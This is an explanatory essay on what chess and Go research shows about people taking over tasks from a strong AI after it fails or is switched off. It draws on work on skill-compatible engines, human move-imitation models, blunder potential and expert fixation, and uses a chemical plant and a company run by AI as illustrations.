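# How far evidence from chess and Go carries over to people taking over from general AI

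## What is human fallback from AI, and why look to chess and Go?

Human fallback is an arrangement for people to take over a task when an AI fails, when someone switches it off, or when the people responsible for it no longer trust it. Any plan to switch off a misbehaving AI depends on human fallback, because the AI's work usually still has to be done. Here, "takeover" means a person taking control from an AI, not an AI seizing power.

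For example, the operators of a chemical plant might run its main reactor for years at a temperature and pressure they know well, learning from experience what each alarm means and how quickly the reactor responds to a valve. The company then installs a learned controller, a program trained on data to adjust the plant for the highest output. Over some months the controller raises the temperature, runs down the coolant reserve and makes hundreds of small corrections an hour to keep the reaction steady. Output rises. Then a sensor fails, the controller shuts down, and an operator has to run the reactor by hand. The plant may be in excellent condition for the controller to run, but the operator has never run it at these settings, cannot make hundreds of corrections an hour, and has less coolant to absorb a mistake.

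The situation the operator takes over, shaped by the AI's earlier choices, is the inherited state. Whether that state is good depends on who has to continue from it. The operator can try to hold the plant where it is, work back towards familiar settings, or shut the reactor down into a safe state, meaning a condition in which people can leave a system alone without harm.

The same problem arises on a larger scale with general AI, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work rather than one game or task. Suppose such a system has run a company's purchasing, software and accounts for two years. It has rewritten the programs, renegotiated the contracts and timed deliveries so that the company holds almost no spare stock. The directors then lose confidence in it and switch it off. Their staff inherit programs that none of them wrote and schedules with no slack, across so many kinds of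 work that no single expert can review it all. This could happen even if the AI was neither hostile nor faulty and had done its job very well.

Direct evidence about such takeovers is hard to get. When a plant fails, nobody can rerun the failure with a different operator, or with a controller that had kept more coolant in reserve. In chess and Go, researchers can come close to this kind of rerun.

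### Why researchers use games

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. The best engines now play far better than any person. Some, like the free chess engine Stockfish, search through possible sequences of moves and evaluate the resulting positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and surpassed people at all three. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source engine based on the same design.

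*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives three conditions a field must meet to serve as a model for how people relate to stronger machines. The AI must already be superhuman, there must be a detailed record of the situations each person faced and the choices they made, and the people must vary widely in skill. Chess meets all three. Engines had passed the best players by 2005. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, with a digital record of every position, move and time taken per move. The players range from beginners to the world champion.

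Engines also let researchers score each decision separately, without waiting for the result of the game. Stockfish evaluates a position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value), which researchers can convert into an estimated probability of winning. They measure a mistake by comparing the estimates before and after the move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish in this way. They could also pick out positions that hundreds of people had faced and count how many made a mistake, which isn't possible at a plant, where hundreds of operators never face an identical emergency.

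A win probability, however, depends on who plays on. If an engine gives White a 90 per cent chance assuming strong play, a club player who takes over the white pieces may have a much smaller one. That difference is close to what an operator loses by inheriting a plant tuned for a controller. The estimate can also be wrong even for strong play. The Spectator Australia described a game in which Stockfish rated a position as practically a certain win for White while Leela had found a defence. Exact values exist only for endings with seven pieces or fewer, which programmers have solved completely.

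Weakening an engine is also a poor way to simulate a less skilled person, because the engine makes different mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish that were limited in how many moves ahead they searched, and found that the stronger versions generally predicted human moves better, even the moves of fairly weak players. They addressed this with Maia, a family of networks that learned from human games to imitate players at particular skill levels. A simulated takeover is therefore more informative when the successor is something like Maia, and more informative still when it is a person.

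Despite these advantages, chess research has paid rather little attention to what people and engines achieve together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped work published from 2023 to 2026 and identified 84 core study families, counting a preprint and its published version as one family. Of these, 63 covered choosing a move. Only seven evaluated whether people and AI do better together than apart, and none of those seven was among the 28 that dealt with large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. No second person independently coded the whole set, so the exact counts could shift a little, but not enough to remove the imbalance.

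Their study also supplies a useful pair of definitions. Write P(H) for how well a person does alone, P(A) for the AI alone and P(H+A) for the two together. Augmentation is the gain over the unaided person:

P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy is the gain over whichever partner is better alone:

P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A player who uses an engine will show large augmentation but often no synergy, since the engine would have done as well alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that people may still contribute by setting objectives or handling exceptions, but that when the AI is much stronger, a person who overrules it is far more likely to make a decision worse than better. This is an argument against taking over too early, but it is weaker once the AI has failed or lost its owners' trust, because the stronger partner is then no longer available.

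Both of these formulas assume the AI is still involved, so fallback needs a different comparison. It should compare how well a person does alone from the state the AI left with how well the same person would have done from a state that people had managed throughout. None of the ten kinds of evaluation in the mapping study makes this comparison.

### How far ahead the engines are

Players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

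expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 400, this comes to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Every 400 rating points multiply the odds by ten, so a lead of 400 means an expected score of ten points to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction.

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, is rated 2823. Stockfish is rated about 3650 on the main list of Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group of volunteers who test engines against one another. Taken at face value, the gap of about 830 points means Carlsen could expect to score less than one point in a hundred games.

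The gap is somewhat suspect because engines earn their ratings against other engines, people earn theirs against other people, and the two groups now hardly ever play each other. It also depends on which rating list is used. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rated the previous version, Stockfish 18, at 4093 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. Subtracting Carlsen's rating would give gaps of 1270 and 1006 points, neither of which means much. The lists do establish the order of the engines and the distances between them, which are still growing. Stockfish's developers reported a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released in September 2026. By the formula, version 19 should score about 0.56 per game against version 18.

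Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, make the gap easier to grasp. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of three matches between versions of the chess engine Leela and the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. When Leela started without a knight, Nakamura lost 14–2 at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. He lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, and drew a still faster match when it started without its queen. By the Elo formula, 14–2 corresponds to a lead of about 340 points for Leela, even without the knight. Sixteen fast games are a small sample, the operators upgraded the engine's hardware before the rook match, and developers had tuned the knight-odds version specially for playing a knight down, as The Spectator Australia noted. Still, an extra knight normally decides a game between strong human players.

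People can also lose the advantage when they play more slowly. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), from the developers of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, concludes that people need near-perfect play to beat the engine, even when they start a rook ahead. Some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent for accuracy, the engine's measure of how good their moves were.

### Five lessons and five features of games

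Work on chess and Go suggests five lessons for anyone who plans a human fallback. As claims still to be tested, they are:

1. Strong play by an AI does not by itself leave situations that people can handle.
2. People do worse in unfamiliar situations.
3. People improve by studying a stronger system.
4. Developers can build an AI that leaves manageable situations, at some cost in strength.
5. A weaker successor has most to lose in favourable situations.

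The fourth claim draws on experiments with skill-compatible engines, which are strong engines that leave positions a weaker partner can play well. The last claim is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a successor who inherits a 95 per cent chance of winning can lose up to 95 percentage points, while one who inherits a 5 per cent chance can lose at most five. It takes evidence to show whether people do squander good positions, and how often.

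Board games have five features that much other work lacks, and one or more of these lessons could depend on each of them. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole board. The plant operator cannot see everything that matters to the outcome, a condition called partial observability, and the failed sensor makes it worse. The rules of a game are fixed, whereas a company's suppliers, laws and software keep changing. A game has a clear objective, so nobody disputes who won. Losing does little harm, since the loser can set up the pieces and start again. Players also have ample time to study, and can give years to the game and a whole evening to one position.

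Experimenters can remove some of these features by using variants of chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest using variants with hidden information, altered rules or unfamiliar starting positions to find out which abilities are specific to ordinary chess and which are more general. Variants are less useful for studying the consequences of failure, because losing a game does little harm under any rules.

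### How to judge whether a lesson carries over

To judge whether a lesson from chess or Go carries over, it is better to identify the mechanism that produces it than to rely on superficial likeness between, say, a chess position and a chemical plant. The next questions are whether that mechanism depends on one of the five features and, if so, whether losing the feature makes it harder or easier for people to take over.

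The claim about unfamiliar situations is an example. One possible mechanism is pattern recognition, which the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon placed at the centre of chess skill in 1973. In their account, experts see meaningful arrangements of pieces at a glance, and these direct them to the moves worth examining. An unfamiliar position offers fewer such arrangements. Plant operators plausibly rely on something similar when they read a panel of instruments, so the mechanism does not seem to be limited to board games. It does depend partly on fixed rules, because a pattern stays useful only as long as the system behaves as it did when the person learned it.

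The lack of fixed rules outside games can make taking over from AI either harder or easier. Old patterns may mislead an operator whose plant has changed. But an operator may also be able to shut down a reactor, call in colleagues or persuade customers to wait, while a chess player in trouble must make a legal move, alone, before the clock runs out.

Even where a mechanism carries over, the numbers attached to it may not. Numbers from one form of chess are unreliable even for another. When Leela played without its two knights in Jerusalem, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. Leela Chess Zero's developers found that surprisingly low compared with their figures from blitz and rapid games, though five games cannot settle much. If a measurement shifts that far between conditions within chess, there is no reason to expect it to hold in a reactor or an accounts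 department. Elo points also describe results against an opponent, and a chemical plant has no opponent. An experiment might show that players lose 50 points when they continue from an engine's positions, and this could be good evidence that operators will struggle with a controller's settings. The company would have to measure at the plant how badly they struggle.

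## How do weaker players fare in positions chosen by a stronger engine?

Weaker players tend to do worse when they continue from an ordinary strong engine's positions than when the engine has allowed for their mistakes. The fullest evidence comes from *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024), in which strong chess engines shared one side of the board with a much weaker program. Only one published experiment, from 2026, appears to have measured how people play on from an engine's choices, and in that experiment the engine chose a single move.

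### Sharing a side with a weak partner

In the main format, the stochastic tag team, two teams play chess. Each team has a senior, a strong engine, and a junior, Maia 1100, the version of Maia that imitates people rated around 1100. Before every move, a fair coin flip decides which partner plays it. Neither partner knows who will move next, and they cannot discuss a plan.

The senior therefore faces a small version of the fallback problem on every turn, since the junior may have to continue from the position it leaves. Leela, the standard engine in these experiments, ignores this and values each move as if strong play will follow. It might leave a knight under attack because it has found a way to win the knight back three moves later. If the coin gives those moves to the junior, who has not found the way to win it back, the team loses the knight.

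Both teams had the same junior, so any consistent difference in their results had to come from the seniors.

### Three engines that allow for their partner

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior that do take the junior into account.

The tree agent adapts Leela's search. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations and assumes strong moves throughout. The tree agent gives some of the turns in that tree to the junior, using Maia to predict its moves. A line that works only if someone finds a difficult move loses value, because half the time the junior would have to find it.

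The expector agent looks a short way ahead and calculates an average. For each move it might make, it works out which positions could follow, how likely each is given the coin flips and Maia's habits, and how good each would be according to a strong engine. In general form, the value of a move m is

value(m) = Σ P(s | m) × W(s)

where s is a position that could follow, P(s | m) is its probability after m, and W(s) is its win probability. The expector plays the move with the highest value.

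Suppose move A gives the team an 80 per cent chance of winning if its next move is correct and 40 per cent if it isn't. The junior finds the correct move only 30 per cent of the time, so the chance of winning when the junior moves next is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 per cent. The senior moves next half the time and finds the correct move, which brings the overall chance to 66 per cent. Move B gives only a 74 per cent chance with a correct next move, but the junior finds that move 90 per cent of the time, and the chance otherwise falls only to 64 per cent. B therefore gives a 73 per cent chance when the junior moves next and 73.5 per cent overall. Leela would choose A because it is better with correct play, while the expector would choose B because it gives this team the better overall chance.

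The attuned agent learns the same kind of preference from practice. It is a neural network that the researchers trained on games in the team format, with the junior as its partner, so that it came to favour moves that led the whole team to win. It doesn't need to predict the junior's replies separately during play, because its training already reflects the junior's habits.

In the second format, hand and brain, the senior is the brain and the junior is the hand. On each turn the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move for a piece of that type, so the senior can never be sure of getting the move it has in mind. If the best move is a knight move but the junior's other likely knight moves are all blunders, a compatible senior may do better to name the bishop. This is like having an AI set the direction and people carry out the work, whereas the tag team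 is closer to a sudden handover.

### How a weaker engine led the stronger team

In the tag team, the expector's team scored 66.5 per cent against the team led by Leela, although the expector scored only 14 per cent against Leela when each played ordinary chess alone. By the Elo formula, the expector was about 315 points weaker than Leela, but its team was about 119 points stronger than Leela's team. The partner-aware agents also did better than Leela in hand and brain, despite being weaker at ordinary chess.

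The result supports the first of the five lessons, that strong play does not by itself leave situations others can handle. It also supports the fourth, that developers can build an AI that leaves such situations if they accept somewhat weaker play. The expector was much weaker, but this mattered only when it had to play a whole game without a junior. For a company choosing a controller, the equivalent would be lower output during all the months when nobody needs to take over.

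Hamade and colleagues also measured the juniors' mistakes directly. Leela's junior lost 4.21 percentage points of win probability per move on average, while the expector's junior lost 3.37, a fifth less. If each junior makes 20 moves in a game, that gap of 0.84 points per move adds up to about 17 points, close to the 16.5 by which the expector's team exceeded an even score. This is only a rough check, since games vary in length and the seniors make mistakes too, but it suggests that the juniors' errors could account for much of the difference between the teams.

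The advantage came about in several ways. The senior's own junior makes smaller mistakes in the positions the senior leaves, which the researchers call helping, and the opposing junior makes larger ones, which they call tricking. The senior also steers the game towards positions that suit its team, which has indirect effects beyond the next exchange of moves.

Only the helping effect matters for human fallback. A chemical plant has no opponent to trap, so the score of 66.5 per cent probably overstates how much a compatible AI could help its successor there. The gap of 0.84 points may also overstate it, since the two juniors were on opposite sides and one of them had to cope with the expector's traps.

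### Why mistakes cost more in winning positions

A junior's errors matter most when its team is ahead, because the team then has more win probability to lose. A blunder that leaves a 20 per cent chance of winning lowers that chance by 70 percentage points if it was 90 per cent before, but by only five if it was 25 per cent. If a senior leads its team into winning positions more often, the junior therefore has to make fewer serious mistakes to keep the average loss the same.

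Not every mistake does more harm in a winning position. A player who is a queen ahead can usually give away a pawn with almost no effect on the likely result. The risk is greatest when the engine's evaluation shows a large advantage that one inaccurate move would erase, as with an attack that must succeed at once.

A controller that tunes a plant for record output may leave it in a similar condition, unless it keeps enough coolant in reserve that an operator can make several mistakes before losing much. The juniors' average loss per move does not show how often people squander good positions.

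### A partner with a different style

Hamade and colleagues found that the engines compatible with one junior partner were not compatible with another that had a different style of play.

This makes sense because all three engines relied on the habits of Maia 1100. Two weak players can lose equally often for different reasons. One may overlook attacks on the king but handle simple endings well, and the other may do the reverse. An engine that has learned to avoid positions where the first player makes mistakes may choose positions where the second does, even if both are rated 1100.

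This is a serious problem for the fourth lesson. A controller trained to leave a reactor manageable for its regular operators might leave it in a state that the contractors who replace them don't understand. If a general AI has run a company for two years, the staff who understood the old systems may have left by the time the directors switch the AI off. A developer would have to know who the successors will be, or train the AI with a wide enough range of possible successors that it doesn't depend on one successor's habits.

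### What the experiments with model players leave open

Results with Maia carry over to people only as far as Maia plays like them. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, measures this by giving an engine positions from real human games and checking how often it plays the move that the person made. A good score shows that Maia imitates people well in positions that people reach. A strong engine may steer the game into positions that players rated 1100 seldom see, where there is less reason to trust the imitation. Unfamiliarity is one reason people find inherited positions hard, so Maia could be least accurate in the positions that matter most for this question.

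Maia also plays without any awareness that it has taken over from another player. Unlike Maia, a person might wonder what the engine's earlier moves were for, lose confidence after a mistake or use up their time trying to understand a strange position. But a person might also recognise that the position is dangerous and look for a simpler way to continue, or learn over several games what kinds of positions the engine tends to leave.

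Handovers by coin flip also differ from most takeovers. Once the junior begins to play, it makes two moves in a row on average before the senior returns, and only one run in 16 lasts five moves or more. The junior therefore seldom has to carry out a long plan alone, and the senior can often repair its mistakes. An operator who takes over from a failed controller has no such help. The seniors also have a reason to prepare for a handover on every move, because one could always come next, whereas a controller may run for months without that pressure.

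Hamade and colleagues left tests with people to future work. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) studied teams of Maia and Leela, again using Maia in place of a person.

### A test with people

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a human test. It studies which move an AI should make for a player who must then finish the game alone. The AI can choose the best move assuming perfect play follows, as Stockfish does, or use a method called Valuemax to choose the move that gives this particular player the best chance.

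They define V(s) as a player's expected result when the player continues alone from position s. Q(s, a) is the expected result when the AI plays move a in that position and the player then continues alone. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The benefit of letting the AI choose the move is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the AI will intervene only once, its best choice is the move with the highest Q. Stockfish instead maximises the expected result when a near-perfect player continues. The two methods choose different moves when a position is promising for a near-perfect player but hard for the weaker player who has to play it.

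To estimate V and Q, the researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from online games, with the players' ratings as an input. They then simulated games from 500,000 positions at five levels of skill. Valuemax did better than Stockfish at every level, but only by a little over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. So in an ordinary position, using one method rather than the other to choose a single move makes little difference on average.

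Detecting a difference of that size would have taken tens of thousands of human games. For the human experiment, Narayanan and colleagues therefore picked 100 positions where their model predicted that Valuemax's move would gain at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and typical human play. They recruited 20 players at local chess clubs. Each played 30 games, ten starting after a human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after Valuemax's. The players finished each game alone against a program that imitated people of similar strength. They had three minutes on the clock, plus two seconds per move.

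Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the Valuemax move than after either of the other moves. In the weakest group, rated 800 to 1600, the difference exceeded 35 percentage points, well above the model's prediction. Players rated 2000 to 2400 showed no detectable difference between Valuemax and Stockfish, although the model had predicted one of at least 20 points.

The finding for weaker players is good evidence that the mechanism in the tag-team experiments also affects people. Some moves that are best for an engine lead to positions that ordinary players handle worse than the positions other moves would lead to. However, the researchers measured the size of the effect in positions they chose because they expected it to be large. We can therefore infer very little from it about how often someone taking over from an engine would meet such a position.

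The result for the strongest group is harder to interpret. Seven players each played ten games per method, giving 70 games per method. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically move the difference between two methods by about eight points, so a true gap of 20 would probably have been visible, but a gap of ten could easily have gone unnoticed. Stronger players may have been able to follow up Stockfish's moves. The model may also have predicted their play badly, which would be a milder form of the mismatched junior problem, since Narayanan and colleagues note that strong human players are especially difficult to imitate.

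In further simulations, the AI could intervene repeatedly. Valuemax did better than Stockfish when interventions were rare but worse when they were frequent. For players rated 800, Valuemax kept its advantage when the AI made up to half of the moves, but for players rated 2400, only up to about one move in twenty. This is because Valuemax assumes the player will make all the later moves, which becomes less true the more often the AI intervenes.

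An AI thus has good reason to choose situations that suit whoever it expects to be in control, whether that is itself or its successor. If its objective doesn't include the possibility that people will take over, strong performance alone will not make it prepare for that.

### Other evidence from people

Ordinary games provide similar evidence. *From Engine-Optimal To Human-Optimal* (Elbert, Landeck and Flath, 2026) examined millions of recurring decisions from online chess and found positions in which people got better results with a move other than the engine's top choice. The paper's model, trained on these results, improved on the engine's recommendations in ambiguous positions. Players chose their own moves, however, so the difference could partly reflect who chose each move. For instance, players who choose a quiet move may have prepared for the resulting position, and someone who inherits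 that position would lack that preparation.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21 chess club members, rated from 400 to 2200, who played hand and brain. Each played a full game with an AI partner and chose before every move whether to be the hand or the brain. Their moves were worse on average right after they switched roles, losing 78.9 centipawns compared with 59.9 otherwise. A statistical model that allowed for differences between players estimated the increase at 28.8 per cent.

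The handover itself may not explain this extra loss, because the players decided when to switch and may have done so when they were already confused. The researchers found no significant difference beforehand in how critical the positions were, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely but does not rule it out. Also, when the player was the brain, the AI partner chose the move, so the AI caused some of the extra loss.

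The partner was also a version of Maia playing at 1500, weaker than some of the participants, so the study cannot show how people cope with the choices of a far stronger system. Its interviews do show that people readily form theories about a partner they can't question. Several players began by assuming the AI was stronger than they were, and one wondered whether there was a deeper reason for an odd choice of piece. Another became convinced that the AI was deliberately playing worse as the game went on. Someone who takes over from an AI might likewise keep a faulty setting because they believe it had a purpose, or undo a necessary one because they distrust the AI.

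People have been playing with an engine's help for much longer, in so-called centaur chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe research in which ordinary chess ability became less useful for predicting results once strong engines helped choose the moves, while skill in selecting, configuring and tuning the engines became more important. The engine stayed available until the end of those games, so a player could do very well without the ability to continue a position alone, which fallback requires.

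No published experiment appears to have let a superhuman engine play a long stretch of a game and then asked a person to finish it without help. In the tag team, engines shaped the whole game, but the player that took over was a program that seldom played for long. In the 2026 experiment, people played on alone to the end, but the engine had contributed only one move. For a fuller test, researchers could let an engine play 20 moves for one side, hand the position to a person, and compare the results with those from human-game positions that had the same win probability. They would need to assign positions at random and include both ordinary positions and ones likely to cause trouble.

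### The Pair Go game of 2017

In one public case, top professionals repeatedly had to continue from a superhuman system's moves. On 26 May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a game of Pair Go, in which two teams of two compete and partners alternate turns. Gu Li, ranked 9 dan, the top professional rank, played Black with AlphaGo against Lian Xiao, ranked 8 dan, who played White with AlphaGo. That same week, AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's best human player, in the first two games of a match.

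CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that the rules did not allow partners to discuss their plans. Problems appeared about 20 minutes into the game. After about 30 stones, both professionals, Gu and Lian, hesitated for long periods because AlphaGo had begun to play against Go tradition on both sides of the board. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and then had to make each move within a minute. He still found a weakness in Black's position on the left, and Gu's side resigned after a fierce fight.

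According to Google (2017), Lian said afterwards that AlphaGo could bring more imagination and creativity into the game, though he did not think it invincible. Gu expected to learn a lot from its surprising moves. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, called the game beautiful and compared the four players to painters sharing a canvas.

The long pauses fit the idea that even experts struggle with a stronger system's unfamiliar choices, but the game does not establish that they do. Both teams paired a professional with AlphaGo, so one such pair was certain to win however well or badly the partners worked together. There was no comparison game in which Gu and Lian had human partners. They may have hesitated because the positions were difficult, because they were trying to guess their partner's plan, or because they were playing an exhibition before a large audience. Their comments came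 at an event that celebrated AlphaGo, and Google published them. Each man alternated moves with AlphaGo, so neither had to play more than one move before it returned, and Lian's recovery on the left was partly AlphaGo's work. A modern engine could score every move and show how often the two professionals went wrong after AlphaGo's moves. Testing whether AlphaGo's moves caused those errors would require giving the professionals the same task with a human partner.

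## What makes an inherited position hard to play?

A position can be hard to take over because few available moves are good enough, or because the player has seen few positions like it. Either cause could explain why Leela's weak partner made larger mistakes than the expector's. Other researchers have studied each cause separately, mostly in positions from human games.

### Few moves that are good enough

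Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied solved chess endings with at most six pieces. They analyzed 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win under perfect play into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions already lost, because no move could make those worse.

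They measured how dangerous a position is by its blunder potential, the number of legal moves that would be blunders (b) divided by the number of all legal moves (n):

β = b / n

If a player has 20 legal moves and 19 of them are blunders, the blunder potential is 19/20 = 0.95. If only five are blunders, it is 5/20 = 0.25. Someone who chose moves at random would blunder with these probabilities.

Real players do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model roughly reproduced their error rates. In the model, a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, which gives

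error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When 19 of 20 possible moves are blunders, the model's amateurs err about 56 per cent of the time and its top players about 16 per cent. When only five of the 20 are blunders, the rates fall to about 2 per cent and 0.3 per cent. So a top player choosing among 19 blunders and one sound move errs more often than an amateur facing only five blunders. In the real games, too, players rated 2700 erred more often when the blunder potential was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

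To compare difficulty with skill and time, the researchers trained a program to predict whether an amateur had blundered. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program was right 75 per cent of the time when it used measures of the position's difficulty, and 73 per cent when it used blunder potential alone. It was right 55 per cent of the time using the players' ratings and 53 per cent using the time left on the clock. Adding either to the measures of difficulty did not improve the prediction.

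Skill still matters. When Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position, across 25 common positions, rating alone predicted errors with 62 per cent accuracy. Small differences in error rate per move also add up. If errors are independent, the model's amateur has a more than one in three chance of blundering at least once in 20 decisions with a blunder potential of 0.25, compared with about one in 16 for the top player. An operator who has to hold a reactor steady through a whole shift makes many such decisions, so it is worth having a skilled one, though skill won't make a narrow state safe.

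In the amateur games used to study the effect of time, each player had three minutes in total, and the error rate hardly changed once a player had more than about ten seconds left. The more dangerous the position, the smaller the proportional benefit of extra time. Because these games were all very fast, they provide little evidence of what an hour of careful study would do.

In a few of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples Anderson and colleagues give, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so nobody had a reason to give up the win deliberately. They found the pattern surprising and did not explain it. A company that picks its best operator to take over from an AI may therefore be picking the wrong person for some situations.

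People are also fairly poor at recognising dangerous positions. An online quiz showed 720 chess enthusiasts pairs of positions and asked in which one White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program, which relied almost entirely on blunder potential. Plant operators may similarly fail to notice how little room for error a controller has left them.

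A position with only one good move can still be easy if that move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) measures the complexity of an engine's best line by its entropy, which is low when the moves are forced and high when several alternatives are viable. Most players struggled with high-entropy lines, which seems to conflict with the findings on blunder potential.

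The conflict is smaller than it looks, because when several moves are about equally good, it can be hard to follow an engine's exact line, but choosing another of those moves does little harm. Blunder potential counts only moves that change the outcome. Anderson and colleagues also found that when just one move was sound, errors became more common as the number of wrong alternatives grew. Blunder potential is the more useful measure for human fallback, since a successor only needs to avoid serious harm, not do what the AI would have done.

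There is also some evidence that people waste good positions. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compares an engine limited to a rating of 1500 with people rated 1500 to 1520. From advantageous positions, the people scored about 0.08 less per game than the engine, and the gap was somewhat larger when the advantage was greater. This supports the idea that a weaker successor has most to lose in favourable situations, although a rating of 1500 may not mean quite the same strength for an engine as for a person.

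### Few familiar patterns

Chase and Simon proposed that chess experts rely on remembered patterns, and later work has added detail to this idea. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes how players learn chunks, small groups of pieces that they recognise as a unit. Some chunks bring to mind the kinds of moves that tend to work in such positions. Chunks that a player uses often can develop into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Rough estimates from computer simulations of memory tests put the number of chunks a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 300,000.

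Chassy and Gobet distinguish this knowledge, which applies to many positions, from knowledge that applies to only one. They studied how long players kept to established openings in 76,562 games, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. A memorised sequence is no longer useful once an engine departs from it, but a tactical idea may still apply. The chemical plant operator's memorised start-up procedure may likewise be useless at the new settings, but understanding how the reaction responds to heat should still help.

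*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) measured how much worse chess experts perform outside the openings they specialise in. It compared two groups of players, each specialising in a different opening. According to *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014), the players ranged from candidate masters to grandmasters, and they had to remember positions and solve problems from both openings, as well as from neutral positions that were hard to assign to any opening. Each group's speciality served as the other group's unfamiliar opening, so a difference in difficulty between the two openings could not explain the result.

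All but one player did best in positions from their own speciality. Outside it, their performance fell by about one standard deviation, or 200 rating points in chess. Under the Elo formula, a player who falls 200 points below a previously equal opponent would expect to score 0.24 points per game instead of 0.5.

The players also considered more moves in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones, and followed each move less far ahead. The pattern account would predict this, because a player who doesn't recognise which moves are promising has to check more of them, which leaves less time to follow each one.

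Shallow search would be especially harmful in a narrow position, where a player may have to look several moves ahead to see why one move works and the others fail. A position that is both unfamiliar and narrow may therefore be harder to play than one that is only unfamiliar or only narrow, though neither of these studies tested the combination.

The study was small, with 24 players according to *RAE's non-specialist gambit could have led to blunders, says study* (Corbyn, 2009). Players also often choose openings because the resulting positions suit them, so part of the difference may come from that fit and not from practice. The unfamiliar positions were ones that other experts play regularly. An engine might lead a player into positions that no expert knows well, where the loss could be larger.

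However, strong players have some advantage in memory experiments even when the pieces are placed at random and the familiar patterns are gone. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that Sala and Gobet combined many such studies and found a correlation of 0.42 between expertise and recall of random material in games. They suggest that experts recognise very small patterns that occur by chance.

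General concepts can help too. Chess players call a bishop "bad" when its own side's pawns block it, and they can apply this idea to positions that look very different. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, Lane and Chang argue that such concepts let experts make sense of unfamiliar arrangements, an ability that a store of familiar patterns cannot explain. If so, teaching operators why a plant behaves as it does could prepare them for states they have never practised.

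### When a familiar solution gets in the way

Some inherited states may look familiar but need an unfamiliar response. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) examines the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from noticing a better one.

In the first experiment, 34 strong players looked for the shortest way to win in a position with two solutions. One was the smothered mate, a famous pattern that forces checkmate in five moves, and the other was a less familiar checkmate in three. All six grandmasters found the shorter one, but only half of the international masters, 18 per cent of the masters and none of the candidate masters did. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move solution.

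To measure the effect, the researchers gave weaker players only the version without the smothered mate. These players did about as well as experts rated roughly 600 points (three standard deviations) higher who had seen the version with both solutions. A second experiment, with more ordinary problems and a different group of experts, gave a similar figure. After finding the first answer, the experts who failed had looked for a better one for about as long as those who succeeded, usually only seconds.

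In both experiments on fixation, the strongest players resisted the effect best. This makes it harder to explain why stronger players blundered more often in some endings. A habit that usually works might have misled them, but then we would expect the strongest players to have done worse in the fixation experiments too.

The third experiment is perhaps closest to a takeover. Twelve specialists in one line of play first saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop on a different square ruled it out. In the final position the bishop was still on that square, but another change made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did. A plant operator who has learned that a certain alarm rules out the usual restart procedure might make the same mistake. If the controller has since changed the cooling so that the restart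 is safe, the operator may dismiss the best option because the alarm is on.

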